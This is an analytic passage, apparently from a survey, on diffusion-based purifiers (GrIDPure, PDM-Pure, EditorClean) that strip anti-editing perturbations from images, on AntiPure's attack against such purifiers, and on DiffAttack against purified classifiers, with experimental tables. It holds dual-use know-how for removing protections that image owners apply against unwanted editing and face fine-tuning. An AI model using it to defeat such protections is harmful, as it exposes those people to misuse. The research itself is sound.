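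The second theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original x. In the notation used here, with high probability:

‖purified − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/ᾱ_t − 1) · C₁ + ½ · ln(1/ᾱ_t) · C₂

Here δ is the perturbation, C₁ is slightly more than √(2n) for an image with n values, and C₂ depends on how large the network's outputs can get. Only the last two terms depend on the timestep, and both grow with it. For a 256 × 256 colour image at timestep 100, the second term alone is over 210, while a 16/255 perturbation has a length of at most 56. The limit is tightest at timestep 0, where the purifier does nothing. The theorem therefore explains why extra noise has a drawback, but the evidence that purification removes perturbations comes from experiments.

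### GrIDPure and PDM-Pure

GrIDPure adapts DiffPure to larger photographs and replaces its single long run with several shorter ones. According to Xue and Chen, it divides a 512 × 512 picture into nine overlapping patches of 256 × 256. Each corner of the picture falls in only one of these patches, so GrIDPure also joins the four corners into a tenth patch. It purifies every patch with a little noise and averages the results where patches overlap.

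Xue and Chen ran GrIDPure with Guided Diffusion, which they thought was too weak to clean pictures well. Their own purifier, PDM-Pure, uses DeepFloyd IF, which was trained on 1.2 billion captioned images. PDM-Pure runs SDEdit on the model's second stage with a small timestep and a general-purpose prompt, enlarges the result with the third stage, and shrinks it back to the original size.

Xue and Chen tested PDM-Pure in the same experiment as the JPEG compression and cropping described earlier. They edited the cleaned pictures with SDEdit and measured the FID between the edits and the original collection, where a lower score means better cleaning. Without protection, the FID was 166. With AdvDM's protection, it was as follows:

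| Cleaning method | How it works | FID of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 297 |
| JPEG, quality 65 | Compresses the file | 296 |
| Crop 20% and resize | Cuts the edges and enlarges the rest | 210 |
| Adv-Clean | Applies a filter, with no trained model | 243 |
| LDM-Pure | Runs SDEdit with a latent model | 300 |
| GrIDPure | Runs SDEdit on patches with Guided Diffusion | 200 |
| PDM-Pure | Runs SDEdit with DeepFloyd IF | 161 |

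PDM-Pure brought the FID back to about the level for unprotected pictures. Xue and Chen report that it was also the best cleaner against the other seven attacks they tested. GrIDPure was second best, with FIDs of 182 to 230 across the eight attacks. In their examples, pictures cleaned by PDM-Pure also worked normally for inpainting, textual inversion and other customisation.

Purifying with the latent model did not help, and with PhotoGuard's protection it raised the FID from 375 to 385. Xue and Chen attribute this to perturbations transferring easily between latent models. The editor needs a purifier that the perturbation does not fool, and pixel-space models meet that condition for every older attack.

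### How much protection survives

Like cropping, purification changes even an unprotected picture, so a fair test also needs to purify unprotected pictures as a control. Zhao and colleagues did this in their study of six protections. They used 42 photographs, mostly of celebrities, each with 10 editing instructions and 5 masks marking the area to repaint.

The study also introduced a purifier called EditorClean. It uses FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model with 12 billion parameters, which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to copy a noisy picture without its noise. They trained it on about 2,000 ordinary photographs with added Gaussian noise and used no protected pictures. Training took about four hours on one graphics card. Cleaning a picture takes about a minute, compared with three minutes for GrIDPure.

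The table compares edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after each kind of cleaning with ordinary edits of the same photographs. Each cell gives the LPIPS, then the FID:

| Protection | No cleaning | JPEG | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 / 0 | 0.18 / 14 | 0.42 / 38 | 0.26 / 19 |
| AdvDM | 0.49 / 60 | 0.45 / 50 | 0.42 / 42 | 0.31 / 25 |
| Mist | 0.56 / 72 | 0.46 / 47 | 0.44 / 38 | 0.34 / 30 |
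| PhotoGuard | 0.55 / 70 | 0.46 / 47 | 0.44 / 39 | 0.37 / 34 |
| Score distillation | 0.52 / 43 | 0.46 / 39 | 0.42 / 34 | 0.28 / 22 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.56 / 53 | 0.34 / 29 | 0.42 / 37 | 0.27 / 20 |
| AdvPaint | 0.58 / 79 | 0.41 / 38 | 0.42 / 36 | 0.27 / 21 |

GrIDPure probably removed almost all of the protection. The difference that remains in its column is probably due to the purifier itself, since in the control GrIDPure changed the edits of unprotected photographs by almost exactly as much. Comparing edits of purified protected photographs directly with edits of purified clean ones would be more conclusive. JPEG compression, by contrast, does little harm to clean photographs but leaves much of the protection in place.

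GrIDPure removes the protection but also leaves the editor with a somewhat worse picture. On ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, edits of unprotected photographs averaged 0.10 after JPEG compression and −0.17 after GrIDPure.

For every protection, cleaning with EditorClean gave the edits closest to ordinary ones. PhotoGuard and Mist kept the most of their effect, but EditorClean adds noise before cleaning, and raising the standard deviation of that noise from 0.10 to 0.15 reduced the LPIPS for PhotoGuard from 0.37 to 0.32. With a budget of 8/255, editing may not require a purifier, since JPEG compression beat EditorClean on pictures protected with DiffusionGuard, with an LPIPS of 0.24 against 0.26.

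EditorClean's success with FLUX.1 Fill, a latent model, qualifies Xue and Chen's conclusion. The LDM-Pure result shows that a latent model can fail as a purifier, but not that every latent model will. Zhao and colleagues attribute EditorClean's success to the mismatch between models. EditorClean also removed much of the protection against Step1X-Edit, another latent transformer, and the LPIPS of the edits fell from 0.34–0.42 to 0.17–0.20. An image owner who defeated every pixel-space purifier would still have to deal with unfamiliar latent ones.

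The controls gave similar results for customisation, which Zhao and colleagues tested with a budget of 8/255. They used textual inversion to learn the styles of three artists, then used CLIP to check whether the generated pictures had the right style. AdvDM's protection reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 9%. GrIDPure raised it back to 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for unprotected paintings that went through GrIDPure.

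### Why a purifier is hard to attack

Shih and colleagues tested AtkPDM, which can disrupt pixel-space models, against JPEG compression and cropping, but reported no tests against purification. A purifier is a harder target than the edits they attacked, which started from timestep 500, because purifiers use very little noise. Meng and colleagues proved a limit on how far SDEdit's output can be from its input, and that limit shrinks as the noise shrinks.

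*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* presents AntiPure, an attack for cases where an editor purifies a few photographs of a person and then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them. Ideally, the attack would maximise the fine-tuned model's loss on the purified pictures, but that requires computing gradients through the whole purification. Yang and colleagues found that five denoising steps of a 256 × 256 purifier could take 25 gigabytes of memory.

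They considered two simpler goals, which point in opposite directions. With P as the purifier and x′ as the altered image:

minimise over x′: ‖P(x′) − x′‖, or maximise over x′: ‖P(x′) − x′‖

The first goal is to make the purifier leave the image unchanged, so that an ordinary protective perturbation survives. Yang and colleagues rejected this goal after purifying a clean image and its altered version 100 times each, at timesteps 50 and 100. The outputs varied far more from run to run than the two inputs differed from each other, so a finely tuned perturbation seemed unlikely to survive. They chose the second goal, making the purifier damage the image.

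This goal has the same flaw as the semantic loss, because a purifier that returned the original x would still leave a distance of ‖x − x′‖. The distance between P(x′) and x would be a better measure.

Yang and colleagues give three reasons why purifiers are difficult to attack. One is that a pixel-space model has no vulnerable encoder, and they found its U-Net very robust in block-by-block measurements. The other two concern how purification works.

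A purifier's weights are frozen, so the pictures it cleans can't damage them. DreamBooth, by contrast, retrains a latent model on the protected pictures, which damages the weights and affects everything the model generates afterwards. At each reverse step of purification, the same denoiser pulls the image back towards ordinary photographs, even if the attack caused an error in the previous step.

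A purifier also runs only at low timesteps, where the photograph determines the layout. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues ran GrIDPure at timestep 10, where the noise has a standard deviation of only about 5.5 levels out of 255. The denoiser regenerates nothing larger than faint grain, so an attack can spoil the texture of a face but can't make the purifier produce a different face.

### AntiPure's two added terms

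AntiPure starts with the semantic loss of the purifier's denoiser and adds two terms. The first, patch-wise frequency guidance, raises the fine detail in the denoiser's estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = [x′_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x′_t, t)] / √ᾱ_t

AntiPure cuts x̂ into patches of s × s pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each. This transform, which JPEG also uses, rewrites a patch as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to the finest ripples. The coefficients for the finest patterns fill the bottom-right quarter of the resulting table, and the loss averages them over that quarter and over all patches:

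L_freq = sigmoid( mean over patches of (4/s²) · Σ DCT(x̂)_{m,n} ), with m and n from s/2 to s − 1

The smallest case shows what this does. A 2 × 2 patch with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has a single coefficient in that quarter:

(a − b − c + d) / 2

Raising the signed sum makes a and d brighter and b and c darker, which gives a tiny checkerboard. In a larger patch, the sum likewise corresponds to one fixed pattern of fine detail. AntiPure pushes every patch towards the same pattern, which is why it produces a uniform grid.

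This term avoids the flaw in the semantic loss because it depends on the estimated clean image, x̂. If the denoiser removes a pattern completely, the pattern does not appear in x̂, so only detail that survives denoising can help the attack.

The second term, erroneous timestep guidance, exploits the fact that the denoiser takes the timestep as an input. AntiPure runs the denoiser on the same noisy image with the correct timestep t and with a wrong one, t_err, usually 999. It then makes the two predictions as similar as possible:

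L_time = −‖ε_θ(x′_t, t_err) − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

The two predictions should normally differ greatly, because a denoiser at timestep 999 should treat nearly all of its input as noise. If they become similar, the denoiser no longer distinguishes well between removing slight noise and generating an image from scratch.

PGD then raises the combined loss, averaged over random noise and over timesteps up to the purifier's starting point:

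L = L_semantic + 0.5 · e^(ᾱ_t − 1) · L_freq + 0.5 · e^(L_time)

The first exponential is meant to give the frequency term more weight at low timesteps, but its effect is slight because it only ranges from about 0.90 at timestep 100 to 1 at timestep 0. For the second, the squared differences in L_time should be averaged rather than summed, because a sum over nearly 200,000 values would make e^(L_time) practically zero and the term would have no effect.

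### AntiPure on two sets of faces

Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on 50 people from each of two face photo datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. They protected four pictures of each person, purified them with 40 passes of GrIDPure, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results with DreamBooth. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. This equals 8 levels out of 255, half the size of a 16/255 budget elsewhere in this literature.

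Their main score is face match, the similarity between generated and real faces according to a face-recognition network. A lower face match means a stronger attack. So does a higher FID or a higher BRISQUE, which estimates how distorted a picture looks without comparing it with another. Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC are attacks designed specifically against fine-tuning:

| Protection | CelebA-HQ: face match | FID | BRISQUE | VGGFace2: face match | FID | BRISQUE |
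|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656 | 78 | 31 | 0.592 | 84 | 37 |
| Mist | 0.669 | 70 | 37 | 0.594 | 78 | 44 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642 | 79 | 32 | 0.594 | 90 | 38 |
| SimAC | 0.673 | 67 | 34 | 0.605 | 75 | 40 |
| AntiPure | 0.611 | 81 | 44 | 0.548 | 91 | 46 |

AntiPure had the best score in every column, though its lead over Anti-DreamBooth on FID was very small. It also led on face match when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains small add-on matrices. On CelebA-HQ, it scored 0.584 and Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.622. AntiPure's alterations were also among the least visible. Their LPIPS on CelebA-HQ, measured with one recognition network, was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for Mist and 0.20 for Anti-DreamBooth, although Mist did slightly better with another network.

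The people in the generated pictures are still recognisable. With AntiPure, the face match on CelebA-HQ was only 0.083 below the 0.694 measured without protection or purification, and some of that drop may come from the purifier. The main effect is visible artefacts, such as speckles and patches of odd texture on the face. Yang and colleagues accept this limit and aim for pictures that people can recognise as fake. That may help someone who fears a convincing forgery, but an editor might be able to retouch the speckles.

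Removing parts of the loss shows that the frequency term matters more than the timestep term. On VGGFace2, the semantic loss alone gave a face match of 0.596. Adding the frequency term lowered this to 0.564, adding the timestep term to 0.590, and adding both to 0.548. On CelebA-HQ, the semantic loss alone gave 0.629, already better than any earlier method. Part of that gain came from attacking the purifier instead of the model that the editor fine-tunes afterwards.

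AntiPure also grew stronger as the editor purified more, while Anti-DreamBooth mostly weakened. These results are for CelebA-HQ:

| GrIDPure passes | Anti-DreamBooth: face match | FID | AntiPure: face match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 125 | 0.636 | 54 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 85 | 0.627 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 81 | 0.608 | 69 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 77 | 0.599 | 78 |

Each pass starts from the previous pass's output, so a pattern that the denoiser reinforces slightly can build up. Judging by the table, an attacker could also get around AntiPure by stopping after 10 passes. An owner would then be better off with Anti-DreamBooth. Yang and colleagues recommend AntiPure as a complement to such methods.

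The experiment had no control group of purified, unprotected photographs. Fine-tuning on unprotected photographs without purification gave an FID of 37 and a BRISQUE of 16. After 40 purification passes, FID was about 78 for both AntiPure and Anti-DreamBooth, so GrIDPure could have caused most of the increase from 37. The gaps between the two methods at that stage in BRISQUE (48 for AntiPure, 30 for Anti-DreamBooth) and face match are better evidence that AntiPure itself causes artefacts.

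Zhao and colleagues did run this control, purifying unprotected pictures, in their DreamBooth experiment, with other subjects and their own GrIDPure settings. The FID rose only from 136 to 140. That suggests the purifier does little harm to fine-tuning, but it may not hold for 40 passes on faces.

AntiPure also requires full access to the purifier. When Yang and colleagues switched the fine-tuned model from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 1.5, AntiPure still gave the lowest face match. They reported no test with a different purifier, however. An editor can choose among several purifiers, including PDM-Pure and EditorClean, so an owner needs to know whether the grid pattern survives those too.

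### Attacks on purifiers that protect classifiers

When a purifier protects a classifier, the attacker must find a small change that still causes a wrong label after purification. Zhao and colleagues show how well purification works against an attacker who ignores it. An attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to zero. Purifying the images with DiffPure first removed nearly all of the attack's effect, raising accuracy on attacked images to 63.2%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images to 64.4%.

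An attacker who knows about the purifier can include it in the gradient calculation. The usual method needs a lot of memory because it stores every intermediate result from hundreds of passes through the U-Net. Nie and colleagues instead solved a second differential equation that carries the gradient back through the reverse process, using the same amount of memory however many steps there are. Their method works for continuous-time diffusion models but not for the discrete steps of DDPM.

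Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, handled the discrete case by computing the gradient one step at a time, much as DIA does for editing by inversion:

1. Run the whole purification and save only the image at each step.
2. Go back to the last step, rerun it from its saved input, and compute the gradient with respect to that input.
3. Free the memory, move to the step before, and multiply by that step's derivatives.
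4. Repeat until the gradient reaches the original image.

One hundred saved images of 256 × 256 take about 80 megabytes. The attack is still slow because it has to run every step forwards twice and backwards once.

Having the exact gradient does not guarantee that it is useful. Over thousands of layers, gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Kang and colleagues therefore added a loss at intermediate steps, which gives the attack a shorter path back to the input:

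maximise over x′: E [ w(t) · d(x_t, x̃_t) ]

Here x_t is the noisy image at timestep t while noise is being added, x̃_t is the image at the same timestep while noise is being removed, and w(t) is a weight. Increasing the difference between the two images makes the purifier rebuild the image inaccurately. Spreading the loss evenly over the timesteps worked better than applying it only at the start or the end.

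DiffAttack lowered accuracy under attack by more than the best earlier attacks did, by over 20 additional percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and over 10 on ImageNet with 4/255. DiffPure's earlier scores had therefore overstated its robustness. Kang and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of noise gave the best defence, since less noise made the purifier easier to attack and more noise reduced accuracy on clean images. DiffHammer later improved such attacks by selecting among random draws instead of averaging over all of them.

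An image owner may not be able to match these successes. A classifier reacts strongly to tiny changes, so a faint trace of the perturbation that survives purification can be enough to produce the wrong label, even if the image looks perfect to a person. An owner trying to disrupt editing by a pixel-space model has to cause damage that people can see in the edited image.

Randomness also helps the attacker of a classifier, at least when one wrong label is enough. If an attack succeeds in 30% of independent runs, the attacker has an 83% chance of getting at least one wrong label in five attempts. If an image owner's protection against editing worked at the same rate, an editor would have a 99.8% chance of getting at least one usable picture in five attempts.

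If an editor purifies a picture and then uses a latent model, that model's encoder could amplify a faint residue of the perturbation, as a classifier can. GrIDPure's developers tried an attack that computes gradients through the purifier, using a faster sampler to save memory, and found it ineffective, according to Yang and colleagues. This was a single attempt, and DiffPure also looked stronger until better attacks appeared. Combining DiffAttack's step-by-step gradient with a loss on the encoder would be a more demanding test.
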